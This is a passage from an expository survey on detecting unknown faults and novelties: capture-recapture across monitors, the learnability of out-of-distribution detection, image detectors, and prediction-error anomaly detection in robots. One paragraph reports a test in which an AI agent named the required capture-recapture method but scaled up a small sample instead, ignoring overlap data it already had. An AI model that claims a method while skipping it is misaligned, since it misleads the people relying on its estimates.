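This can happen even if no fault is completely invisible to both monitors. Suppose each monitor catches 80% of 100 easy faults and 20% of 100 hard ones. Each finds 100 faults, and even if they work independently on every fault, 68 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 147 faults in total, which would mean that about 15 were missed by both monitors, when the actual number is 68.

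The estimate can also be too high. If one monitor covers mainly the north end of the warehouse and the other mainly the south, few faults will be on both lists. If no fault is on both, the formula divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026), which applies capture–recapture after the fact to reviews of AI-assisted work, reports a similar case in which one tool found almost no errors such as false citations and wrong arithmetic, and the other found almost all of them. A second monitor with different strengths is very useful for finding faults, but the overlap between the two lists then can't be used to estimate how many remain.

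Public health researchers have long worked with sources that depend on each other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes the warning that, with two sources, neither independence nor equal chances of detection can be "directly tested". *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* found two official sources of death records so interdependent that it treated them as one and compared them with church records. An overseer's designers could likewise treat two monitors that share a camera or a training set as one source and compare them with a separate source.

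A third source makes it possible to check whether the first two are dependent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources for this reason, but found only one study that used three. A third monitor does not help detect faults that none of the three can sense, however, because those faults appear on none of their lists.

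A suitable method helps only if an AI agent uses it. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to estimate how many distinct high-value documents a set of sources contained. The instructions called for capture–recapture because some sources held copies of the same documents. The agent named the method but scaled up a small sample instead, ignoring document fingerprints it had already downloaded that could have shown the overlap.

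### Recognising an unknown kind from known examples

Good–Turing and capture–recapture start from a log in which somebody has already recognised each incident, but an overseer with a camera has to recognise incidents itself. It must decide whether each image shows a kind of thing from its training data or something else. This task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm can learn to detect inputs from outside its training distribution. They use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, in which a learner succeeds if, given enough examples, it very probably finds a rule almost as good as the best one available. For ordinary classification, this is possible with any source of data as long as the set of candidate rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension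 measures how rich the set is by the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide into two groups in every possible way.

In OOD detection, the learner trains only on known kinds but faces a mixture of known and unknown kinds afterwards. If α is the share of unknown inputs, the error of a rule h is:

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

R_in is the rule's error on known inputs and R_out is its error on unknown ones. Fang and colleagues prove that learning is possible only if, for every α below 1:

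min R_α = (1 − α) · min R_in + α · min R_out

Each minimum is the lowest error that any candidate rule can reach or approach. In words, a single rule must be able to do as well on known inputs and on unknown inputs as the best rule for each alone.

An example with overlapping images shows why. Suppose half the images of dry floors are matt and half are shiny from glare, while half the images of oily floors are shiny and half show rainbow colours. The overseer trains on dry floors only. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on dry floors, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on oily floors, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. But no single rule can classify the shiny images correctly for both kinds of floor. If half the floors are oily, even the best rule is wrong 25% of the time, so the condition fails.

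The best rule also depends on what share of floors are oily, which the overseer cannot learn. It should accept shiny images if 10% of floors are oily and reject them if 90% are. Its training data are the same in both cases, so it will follow the same rule.

Fang and colleagues' first impossibility theorem follows from cases like this. If known and unknown inputs may come from any sources, including overlapping ones, no algorithm can learn OOD detection unless the candidate rules all accept and reject the same inputs.

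Learning can be impossible even when no input can be both known and unknown. The paper's second theorem shows that this happens if the rules have a finite VC dimension, every input is one that some rule would reject, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Similar theorems hold when success is measured by AUROC. For standard neural networks, learning without overlap is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different images, but that number is so large that the result is of little practical help.

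### Why more data on known kinds does not help

Suppose the overseer has trained on thousands of images of dry floors and then receives an image unlike any of them. The image might show an unusual dry floor or oil. The training data could be identical in both cases, so the overseer must give the same verdict and will be wrong in one of them.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of argument in a closely related problem, where a learner sees only examples that belong to a category and must work out the category's limits. Some unseen inputs must also belong, because every candidate category that fits the examples includes them. The examples provide no information about which other inputs to reject. *GradPCA* (2025) states the same limit for OOD detection. For any detector and any source of known inputs, the detector does no better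 than guessing on some source of unknown inputs.

A learner's inferences about unseen things therefore depend on the possibilities it starts with. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, the category is {1}, {2} or {1, 2, i}, where i is some whole number from 3 upwards. A learner that has seen only 1s and 2s, and many of each, can conclude that the category has a third member, but it has no information about which number that is. It can detect the missing member only because it was told which categories are possible.

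Fang and colleagues also prove positive results, which again depend on restrictions set in advance. For example, learning is possible if a perfect rule exists, the set of rules is not too rich, and the inputs cannot concentrate too heavily in any small region. With suitable rules, it is also possible if unknown inputs are always some minimum distance from known ones. Learning may be impossible when the two are similar, as with handwritten digits and letters, and Fang and colleagues leave a full theory of such cases open.

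### Dropping the fixed number of examples

Fang and colleagues require an algorithm to reach a given accuracy at the same rate for every source of data under consideration. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call this uniform learnability in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* and compare it with a weaker, non-uniform version. A non-uniform learner must still stop eventually and, with high probability, produce an accurate rule, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

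Their main results, all for cases without overlap, are:

| What the designer assumes | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, and nothing more | Impossible | Impossible |
| Unknown inputs are more than a known distance away from known ones | Possible | Possible if the known inputs also fit in a region of known maximum width |
| Known inputs, or unknown inputs, have a smooth density with known limits on how fast it changes | Possible | Possible under the same extra condition |
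| Known inputs fill a convex region (one with no dents or holes) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The region is convex and the known inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough when a perfect rule exists. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, known inputs can be any number from 0 to 1 except a single number x, and every unknown input is x. The VC dimension is 1, but any finite set of examples leaves out infinitely many numbers, so the learner cannot tell which of them is x. Garov and Chaudhuri show that without further assumptions, every learner has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some cases, which is 25% if half the inputs are unknown.

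The learner for the second row accepts an input if it lies within the assumed distance of some training example, and otherwise rejects it. Suppose a floor sensor gives readings between 10 and 20 on dry floors, and the designers assume that every hazard gives a reading more than 3 units outside that range. After training readings of 10.5, 14 and 19, the overseer accepts anything from 7.5 to 22. This includes every dry-floor reading and excludes every hazard, since hazards give readings below 7 or above 23.

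This learner never accepts a hazard, even after a single training example. Reducing its false alarms takes an unknown amount of time, because the overseer rejects any dry floor whose reading is too far from those it has seen. It can measure its false alarm rate on new readings from dry floors, so it can tell when it has trained enough. If refusing routes at first is acceptable, the non-uniform guarantee is more valuable than its definition suggests, because the operator is protected from the start, even though nobody can say in advance when the warehouse will run normally.

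The protection depends entirely on the assumed distance. If a thin film of oil reads 20.5, the overseer accepts it, and no number of readings from dry floors will reveal the mistake. The designers have to know how close a hazard's readings can come to normal ones, even for hazards they have never thought of.

Images make this harder. A few examples can cover the known region when the sensor produces one number, but how many are needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Designers often avoid this problem by using a neural network to compress the images into codes, then measuring distances between the codes. But the codes can discard details that matter, as happened with the loose block in the maze. If an oily floor and a dry one get the same code, the distance between them is zero, and the training data contain no sign that the assumption has failed.

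## Image experiments on recognising unknown classes and missed objects

The learnability theorems describe worst cases, such as a dry floor and an oily one that produce the same image. Experiments measure how often detectors succeed on real photographs.

Suppose the warehouse overseer gets a camera and a classifier, a program that labels each image "robot", "shelf" or "box". An ordinary classifier has to choose one of these labels even for a picture of a forklift. In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues defined open-set recognition, a task in which the system must also reject images from classes absent from its training. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that open-set recognition methods lower the probability of every known class towards zero the further an image is from the training data.

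Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult brought the idea to deep neural networks in 2016 with a method called OpenMax. It measures how far an image's class scores lie from the average scores for each known class. If they lie too far from a class, OpenMax lowers that class's score and transfers the difference to an extra class called "unknown". Researchers have since proposed dozens of other ways to score how unfamiliar an image is, most under the name "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection".

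### Three ways to score an image

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a score f_c for each class c and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p(c | x) = exp(f_c) / Σₖ exp(f_k)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability the classifier gives to any class. If an image scores 5 for robot, 1 for shelf and 0 for box, the largest probability is 0.98. If it scores 2, 1.5 and 1, the largest is 0.51. With a threshold of 0.7, the overseer accepts the first image as a robot and flags the second as unknown. But the probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, as they do in a Bayesian posterior, so a forklift with robot-like wheels could also get 0.98 for "robot".

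A second detector uses the network's features, the list of numbers that it computes just before the class scores. Let φ(x) be the features of image x, μ_c the average features of the training images in class c, and Σ a matrix that describes how features vary around those averages. The Mahalanobis distance from the image to class c is:

d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The detector flags the image if even the nearest class is too far away. The matrix gives more weight to features that normally vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A gap of 2 units from the average on the first feature adds 1 to the image's distance, while the same gap on the second adds 16.

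This distance assumes that the features of every class spread around their average in the same bell-shaped way. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that many networks violate this assumption. In those networks, any image with small feature values tends to look familiar, so the detector can accept even a plain black image. Dividing each image's features by their length reduced the problem. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector missed an average of 34.9% of unknown images across 44 networks, down from 42.5%. The miss rate still ranged from 17.7% to 52.5% depending on the network.

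The third detector uses a generative model trained to estimate the probability density p(x) of the known images. It scores an image x as −log p(x), so an image with a low estimated density gets a high score.

No score is best in every setting. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares several scores on a standard network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. On images very different from those classes, it reports an AUROC of 0.89 for OpenMax, 0.85 for maximum softmax probability and 0.74 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

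### Features that a classifier never learned

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of score. Softmax probabilities measure the network's uncertainty about which known label to assign, and feature distances measure how unusual its internal representation of an image is, but neither measures whether the image shows something unknown.

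In the simplest experiment, a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When the network was then shown dogs, the Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could separate cats from the other two classes using any feature that distinguishes animals from vehicles, so it didn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs. Its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely.

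To measure how much of the error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on features from four ImageNet networks. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on both known and unknown images, which a real detector could not be, and tested on new examples of each. They treat 1 minus its AUROC as irreducible error, meaning error that no detector using those features can remove. On the harder collections of unknown images, even the oracle could not cleanly separate known from unknown. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot. But the oracle was trained on unknown images, so its failures are still good evidence that the features lack information.

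Some of the error comes from features that carry no useful information. Li and colleagues analysed known and unknown images together and kept only the 32 to 256 combinations of features that gave the Mahalanobis detector its best result. This raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. However, the best choice depended on which unknown images they wanted to detect. For one network, the 32 combinations that helped most with one collection of unknown images made detection worse on two others, one of textures and one of plants and animals. A designer who doesn't know what will be missing therefore cannot know which features to keep.

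A network's confidence can be low for images of known classes and high for images of unknown ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network is reasonably unsure which label to give them. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores distinguished these ambiguous photographs from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped patterns, which belong to no known class, as about familiar objects. Across 14 networks and three collections of unknown images, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 66.5% of unknown ones.

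### Larger models, ensembles and an "unseen" class

Training several networks and flagging images on which they disagree may fail to detect unknown classes. Their disagreement reflects uncertainty about the network's parameters due to limited training data, and more data reduces that uncertainty for known and unknown images alike. With unlimited pictures of cats and trucks, every network might learn the same boundary between them and put dogs on the same side of it. Li and colleagues tested a Bayesian version of this method on airplanes, dogs and trucks, and it got worse at detecting unknown images as they added training data.

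They also tried adding an "unseen" class, training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network learns what belongs in the extra class from the examples the designer supplies, so the class does not cover every unknown object.

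Larger models help because broader training produces more varied features. The largest network in the study, trained on images from across the internet, still had an irreducible error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes outside the 1,000 known ones. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle, partly because it could not identify which features mattered.

This account applies most strongly to networks trained only to separate the known classes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that broad training improves detection, but point out that some of the best networks had already trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. Their earlier training therefore included the supposedly unknown classes, although the final classifier was trained only on the known ones.

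### When low density is the right signal

Generative models don't depend on class labels, but a model trained on known images estimates only p_in(x), how probable an image is under the known source. The best possible ranking of images uses the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), so it also requires p_out(x), how probable the image is under the unknown source.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that the denominator alone is enough to rank inputs if unknown inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. In that case p_out is constant, so ranking inputs by low density gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio.

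Li and colleagues give an example where the unknown inputs are clustered instead. Known inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and unknown inputs are drawn from an equally wide curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the known numbers rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although unknown numbers are far more common near 2, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the known numbers far below zero rates larger numbers as more suspicious. This happens to suit the example, and the model's AUROC is about 0.92.

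The two results are compatible, but a designer usually cannot check whether unknown inputs are evenly spread. The answer also depends on the scale of measurement, since numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10 are no longer evenly spread once squared. Järve and colleagues therefore estimated density from a network's features instead of from pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, two versions of their density score separated known images from similar unknown ones with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.89, close to the best rival's 0.91. On a set with 200 ImageNet classes, the two versions scored only 0.52 and 0.59, while the best rival scored 0.84. Järve and colleagues suspect their model was too small for 200 classes.

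### Where detectors now do well

With good enough features, even a simple distance measure can separate known from unknown images almost perfectly on some tests. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to features from DINOv3, a large general-purpose image network, without using class labels. Over nine pairings of known and unknown image collections, the largest version averaged an AUROC of 0.994, and its lowest score was 0.970. An older detector based on a generative model averaged 0.742 on the same pairings.

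Unknown images that resemble known classes remain harder. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, use CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Their detector compares each image with the names of the known classes and with 2,000 "negative" texts chosen because they match the known images poorly. Let K be the total match with the known names and N the total match with the negative texts, after an exponential formula like softmax. The score is:

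S(x) = K / (K + N)

A low score means the image fits the negative texts better. While it runs, the detector also turns images it confidently rejects into more negative texts. With ImageNet as the known classes, its AUROC was 0.967 for very different images but 0.822 for similar ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it missed 17% of the very different images and 65% of the similar ones.

The negative texts partly solve the problem of assigning a likelihood to "none of these", because they list thousands of things the image might show. This would be a real improvement for the warehouse, since a network that has seen forklifts elsewhere can recognise that a forklift is not a robot even if the overseer has no category for forklifts. The results are weaker evidence about objects that were also absent from the network's training.

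### Detecting a novelty without identifying its type

A suspicion score of 0.9 could come from oil on the floor or a smear on the lens. The overseer can't tell from the score alone whether to close the aisle or ask someone to clean the camera.

Jaziri and colleagues tested how serious this problem is, using CIFAR-10 as the known images and several types of unfamiliar input, including butterflies, handwritten digits, flipped images and images altered to fool a classifier. Existing detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs well. Even a program trained to identify the type of unfamiliar input from the detectors' scores was much less accurate, because the scores for different types overlapped heavily.

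Jaziri and colleagues also prove that if many different inputs can receive the same score, several different sources of inputs can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. No test that uses only the score can tell such sources apart. Their method adds noise to an image, uses a generative model to remove it in stages, and records several measures of the difference along the way. These numbers preserve more information about the type of change than a single score does, and the researchers report that the method can classify types as well as detect unfamiliar inputs. However, someone still has to recognise examples of a type to name it.

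### Objects that the detector never finds

All these scores need an image or a region to evaluate. In a scene with many objects, an object detector draws a box around each object it finds, then labels it. If it draws a box around a forklift and labels it "robot", an OOD score may catch the mistake. But if it draws no box around a pedestrian, there is no region to score, and an automated vehicle might drive on. The pedestrian is a missing individual from a familiar class, so the failure may have nothing to do with novelty.

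Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict these silent failures. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 64,115 photographs of people and marked each photograph as unsafe if it missed anyone. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It takes YOLOv8's internal features for the photograph.
2. It takes a description of the same photograph from DINO, a general-purpose image network trained without labels.
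3. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers, with the YOLOv8 list also drawing on DINO's description.
4. It measures the angle between the two lists and rejects the photograph if the angle is too large.

Training makes the angle small for photographs in which YOLOv8 found everyone and large for the others. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the 2,693 test photographs. With the monitor set for a false alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. The monitor's AUROC for separating safe photographs from unsafe ones was 0.929.

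Three standard OOD methods, adapted to the same task, had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543. This is expected if most missed people appear in ordinary photographs, where they may be partly hidden or in an unusual pose. The comparison favours the new monitor because it was trained on examples of failure and the OOD methods were not. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tested a simpler monitor that used the same safety labels but only DINO's features. YOLOv8 found 69.1% of the people in the photographs that the simpler monitor accepted, so combining the two networks seems to matter.

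The improvement was much smaller in unfamiliar visual styles. Averaged across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, YOLOv8 found 29.1% of the people without the monitor and 34.2% in the images that the monitor accepted, so it still missed about two thirds of the people in accepted images. In bad weather, the share it found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%.

The monitor also cannot locate the missed person, because it gives one output for the whole image. An overseer could still respond by slowing down or asking a human to look. Training such a monitor requires somebody to label the objects the detector missed, which is possible when those objects are people but not when they are of a kind nobody has thought of.

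### Open-vocabulary detectors and known backgrounds

Open-vocabulary detectors are meant to find objects outside a fixed set of training classes. But Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) point out in *Identifying the Unknown* that many need a list of object names each time they run. A warehouse detector given the words "robot", "shelf" and "forklift" does not search for a dropped tool. The detector YOLOE can run without such a list by choosing from a built-in vocabulary of 4,585 terms.

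Allgeuer and colleagues tried to find objects first and name them afterwards. They took 7,500 photographs of a robot's empty table under different lighting and from different angles. Then they pasted pictures of objects into the photographs and trained a network to reconstruct the table without the objects. When a real object is on the table, the network still reconstructs an empty table, so the difference between the photograph and the reconstruction shows where the object is. The network also directly marks areas as out of place. A second network then names each object from a vocabulary of about 43,000 nouns.

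On 38 photographs containing 48 unusual objects, such as an audio amplifier and a carabiner, the new system correctly found and named up to 82.6% of the objects, compared with 14.2% for the best version of YOLOE. Rival systems still did worse when given a list of object names. On a separate set of more ordinary objects, the best rival with a list had an average precision of 28%, while the new system had 67% with the same list. Average precision falls with both missed objects and false detections.

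The new system had part of this advantage because it had trained on the table used in the test and the other systems had not. The method suits a place whose normal appearance is known and stable. It also worked with a moving camera inside an aircraft fuselage, after training on photographs of the interior. A busy street would be much harder, since its normal appearance changes all the time.

In the warehouse, a system like this could flag the oil in aisle 7 even if it had no category for spills, as long as the oil visibly changed the floor. It might also suggest a name for the oil. But it would treat a fourth robot that appeared in all the training photographs as part of the background. Allgeuer and colleagues use this effect deliberately by including harmless objects in some of the training photographs so that the system ignores them later.

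## Experiments that use prediction error as a sign of something unmodelled

The system that found objects on a robot's table compared each photograph with a reconstruction of the empty table. A learned world model predicts the next sensor readings, so an overseer can make a similar comparison over time by checking each prediction against the readings that follow. As with the oil in aisle 7, an error much larger than usual suggests that something is affecting the readings, even if the model has no category for it.

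### From a prediction to an alarm

Suppose the warehouse overseer has learned from months of records how its robots move. Every second, it repeats four steps for each robot:

1. It predicts where the robot will be one second later, given its current position and command.
2. When the next report arrives, it measures the distance between the predicted and reported positions.
3. It compares this error with the errors from normal running. If those averaged 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5, an error of 30 centimetres is four standard deviations above average, which gives it a z-score of 4.
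4. It raises an alarm if the z-score is above a threshold, such as 3.

One garbled radio report could trigger this alarm. Designers can require several large errors in a row, which reduces false alarms but delays real ones. They can also use a sequential test, which accumulates evidence from many small errors. One such test is CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total S and updates it with each new z-score:

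S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

Suppose the alarm goes off when S reaches 5. If a worn wheel raises every z-score to 1, no score reaches the simple threshold of 3, but S grows by 0.5 a second and reaches 5 after ten seconds. Like a posterior predictive check, either test can detect only changes that affect the number it computes.

### Sudden changes

The program DreamerV3 learns a world model and uses it to train a robot's controller. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running. At each step the model predicted the next 16 steps, and they later averaged the absolute differences between those predictions and what happened.

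In one simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps before gravity increased by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept trying to get up, and the prediction error rose with each fall. In another, a robot arm was holding a ball in place when the experimenters tripled the gear ratio of its elbow to imitate a defective actuator, and the error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. The experimenters also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick, which caused a clear peak in the error that lasted until the quadcopter regained its balance.

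The robot arm also shows how hard it can be to set a threshold. Earlier in the same run, the error had peaked at about 1.5 while the healthy arm was fetching the ball. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the defect would therefore have raised a false alarm then. The overseer would need a separate normal range for each phase of the task or for each joint.

Domberg and Schildbach found that some changes were lost in the noise of the average error but often still showed up in individual readings. If one reading out of 100 has an error of 11 instead of 1, the average rises only from 1 to 1.1. Testing each reading separately would reveal the change, but running 100 tests also creates more chances for false alarms. Example runs like these show that a change can raise the error, but not how often the method would miss a change or raise a false alarm.

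### Slow changes

Sensors often degrade gradually. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested whether prediction error reveals this, using four simulated walking robots. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an offset to each robot's velocity readings that grew by a fixed amount per step for up to 700 more steps. The experiment covered 16 growth rates, with 80 runs for each combination of conditions. Three kinds of detector were used to check the prediction error for a high average, a high variance or individually extreme values.

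Detection went from almost never to almost always over a narrow range of growth rates. The position of that range varied with the robot and with the detector's settings. For the detector that used averages, the results were:

| Robot | Average squared error in normal running | Smallest detectable growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 |
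| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 |

Hopper had the most accurate world model, but drift had to be faster there than in any other environment before the detector flagged it. Larger networks reduced HalfCheetah's prediction error from 0.254 to 0.145 but left the smallest detectable drift essentially unchanged, because the detector divides each error by the normal spread of errors, which had also shrunk.

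For three of the four robots, the detector's settings accounted for at least 89% of the variation in the smallest detectable drift. A single formula for all four robots accounted for only 45%. Hong concludes that the smallest detectable drift depends on the noise, the detector and the environment together. A designer would therefore have to measure it in each new setup instead of reusing the value from another robot.

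An alarm can also come too late. When Hopper's readings drifted by 0.05 per step, Hopper fell after 25 steps on average, but the detector needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is a fragile test case, since it fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift. But the same problem would arise wherever an accident happens before the detector has enough data.

Hong also tested offsets that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and reports that no detector caught them at any strength. He attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling over each cycle. That explanation is incomplete, because the detectors use squared errors, which cannot cancel. The result is also hard to reconcile with the false alarm rates of 12% to 44% that he reports for Walker2d with almost no drift, since those false alarms should have continued during the cyclical drift. Until someone repeats the experiment,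 the result is weak evidence that prediction error can never reveal periodic faults.

### Checking a plan before acting

One way to avoid late alarms is to check a plan before the robot moves. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, did this with a simulated robot that arranged particles, rope or cloth to match a picture. For each candidate plan, a world model predicted the state after every action. A second network, trained to compress and reconstruct states from the same training data, then tried to reconstruct each prediction. A poor reconstruction suggested that the plan led somewhere the world model had not learned about. The planner chose the plan with the lowest total cost:

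L = L_g + w · Σ L_r

L_g is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, L_r is the reconstruction error for each predicted state, and w sets how strongly the planner avoids unfamiliar states. With w at 0.25, the average final distance from the goal fell from 9.23 to 5.37 for cloth, from 1.39 to 1.15 for rope and from 0.39 to 0.36 for particles. With w at 0.125, the result for particles was worse than with no penalty. Each average covers only five scenes, so the small improvement for particles could be due to chance.

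Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method discourages the robot from entering any unseen state, including harmless ones. The method also evaluates only predicted states. If a warehouse model has no representation of oil, it predicts an ordinary trip down aisle 7, and the method treats that trip as familiar. The method can therefore keep an overseer from relying on its model in places the training data did not cover, but it cannot detect that a familiar place has changed.

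### Changes that leave the readings looking normal

Suppose a robot receives commands to drive at 1 or 2 metres per second, equally often, and obeys them. Then a wiring fault swaps the two speeds. The robot still drives at each speed half the time, so the commands and the speeds each look normal on their own, and the fault is visible only when each speed is compared with its command.

Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, define unknown unknowns as situations absent from a system's development and testing in which the system's dynamics change but the distribution of its data does not. They argue that detectors which look for unusual data are badly suited to these situations, and they built eight benchmarks to test detectors on them. The benchmarks' training data contain ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, while the test data contain both.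 According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, six benchmarks are synthetic and cover systems such as drones and automated insulin delivery. The other two use real recordings, one of a blocked drug-delivery tube and one of epileptic seizures.

Existing detectors did much worse on these benchmarks once Banerjee and Gupta removed two common practices that inflate scores. The first is point adjustment, under which a detector that flags only the last of a fault's 100 readings gets credit for all 100. The second is choosing the alarm threshold using the test data and their labels, which an overseer would not have once deployed. When both were allowed, even a fixed rule that had learned nothing could match or beat leading detectors. High published scores in this field may therefore be poor evidence of how a detector would perform in a warehouse.

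Banerjee and Gupta's own method, SPIE-AD, fits a short equation to each stretch of recent readings and checks whether the equation has changed. For the robot with swapped speeds, the equation would change from "speed = command" to "speed = 3 − command". According to Papernotes, the method sets the normal range for the equation's coefficients using only training data, with no labelled faults. SPIE-AD beat the existing detectors on all eight benchmarks and on six other datasets, though by a smaller margin on real data than on most of the synthetic sets. For the blocked tube, Papernotes reports an F1 score of 70 out of 100, compared with 58 for the best rival. The F1 score penalises both missed faults and false alarms.

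These benchmarks do not refute the use of prediction error in general. A world model that predicts speed from the command would be wrong at every step after the swap. But a learned model might predict each speed mainly from the previous speed, which works well if commands rarely change. That model's error would hardly rise after the swap. A designer can reduce this risk by testing whether the model's predictions respond correctly when the command changes.

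SPIE-AD still needs the fault to change some relationship between things the sensors measure, so it would also miss the slowly overheating battery.

### What the experimenters choose to change

In the simulations and the quadcopter test, the experimenters chose what would change and when. Most of the sudden changes had large effects on the sensors. Fifty percent more gravity made the figure fall over, and the altered elbow made the ball bounce violently in the robot's grip. Anyone watching could have noticed both effects without a world model. Hong systematically varied the size of the change, but always applied it to velocity readings.

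Experimenters can't draw a random sample of the things designers have failed to think of, so a detector that catches 90% of the changes on an experimenter's list might catch far fewer of the changes that occur in use. The average score also depends on which changes are on the list. In the lunar lander tests by Mittag and colleagues, detectors did far better on noisy sensors than on a subtle change in the lander's motion, so adding more tests with noisy sensors would have raised the average without improving any detector.

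Experimenters also know that their normal data are clean. Hong's detectors learned the usual error from 300 undisturbed steps. A real overseer may set its normal range after a fault has begun, as the engineers did when they measured the robots' speed with the interference already present. The real quadcopter had a milder version of this problem. From the start of the flight, its vertical speed never quite matched the predictions, probably because it climbed more slowly than the simulated one.

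### From an alarm to an explanation

The pattern of errors can show where to look for a cause. When Domberg and Schildbach changed the arm's elbow, the largest error was in the elbow's rotation speed, while the joints on either side changed little. Changes that affected the whole environment, such as stronger gravity, often caused small errors in many readings. But they stress that their method detects abnormal situations without interpreting them. An overseer could trace the fault to the elbow and still not know whether a gear had slipped or something was pushing on the arm.

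*PIA* (2026) makes this kind of localisation easier for people to use. A language model designs equations that should hold between an industrial plant's sensors, and a monitor raises an alarm when an equation stops holding. Each equation refers to named equipment, so the alarm points to the component under attack, although it does not identify the type of manipulation. The language model's general knowledge was not enough to design good equations, and those it wrote from a description of the plant alone were sensible but too loose. It achieved nearly the same detection quality as the full system when it worked from unnamed signals, so the description was mainly useful for labelling the alarms.

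An agent can also use a failed prediction to repair its model. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes WorldCloner, an agent whose world model consists of rules, such as that a yellow key opens a door. Each rule lists the range of conditions in which it applies. If the agent meets a case outside that range, it can widen the range to include the case. If an observation contradicts the rule, the agent splits the rule to exclude that case and adds a new rule for what happened. It then uses the revised rules to simulate the changed world and practises in the simulation.

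Balloch compared WorldCloner with two other learning agents, Dreamer and PPO, in small grid worlds. When a blue key replaced the yellow one, Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO. When deadly lava became safe and opened a shortcut, WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut, probably because an agent that has learned to avoid lava never steps on it and so never observes anything that contradicts its model. An overseer that closes a dangerous aisle would have the same difficulty finding out that the aisle had become safe. WorldCloner repairs its rules using properties that its designer supplied, such as the colour of a key, so it can correct a rule about keys but cannot add a concept that the rules have no way to express.

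### Proposing what is missing and testing it

HUME, the household robot system by Xiao and colleagues, goes further by guessing what its model lacks and testing the guesses. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, translates an instruction into a logical goal. The system compares the goal with its world model to find what is missing.
2. The language model proposes guesses to fill the gaps and states how to test them. For example, the robot may need to hold a drink to see whether it is sugar-free.
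3. A planner marks each guess as unknown. It counts an action on an untested object as ten times as costly as the same action on a known one, which encourages the robot to test its guesses early.
4. The robot carries out the plan and checks each guess with an object detector or a model that interprets images. If a guess is wrong, the system makes another and plans again.

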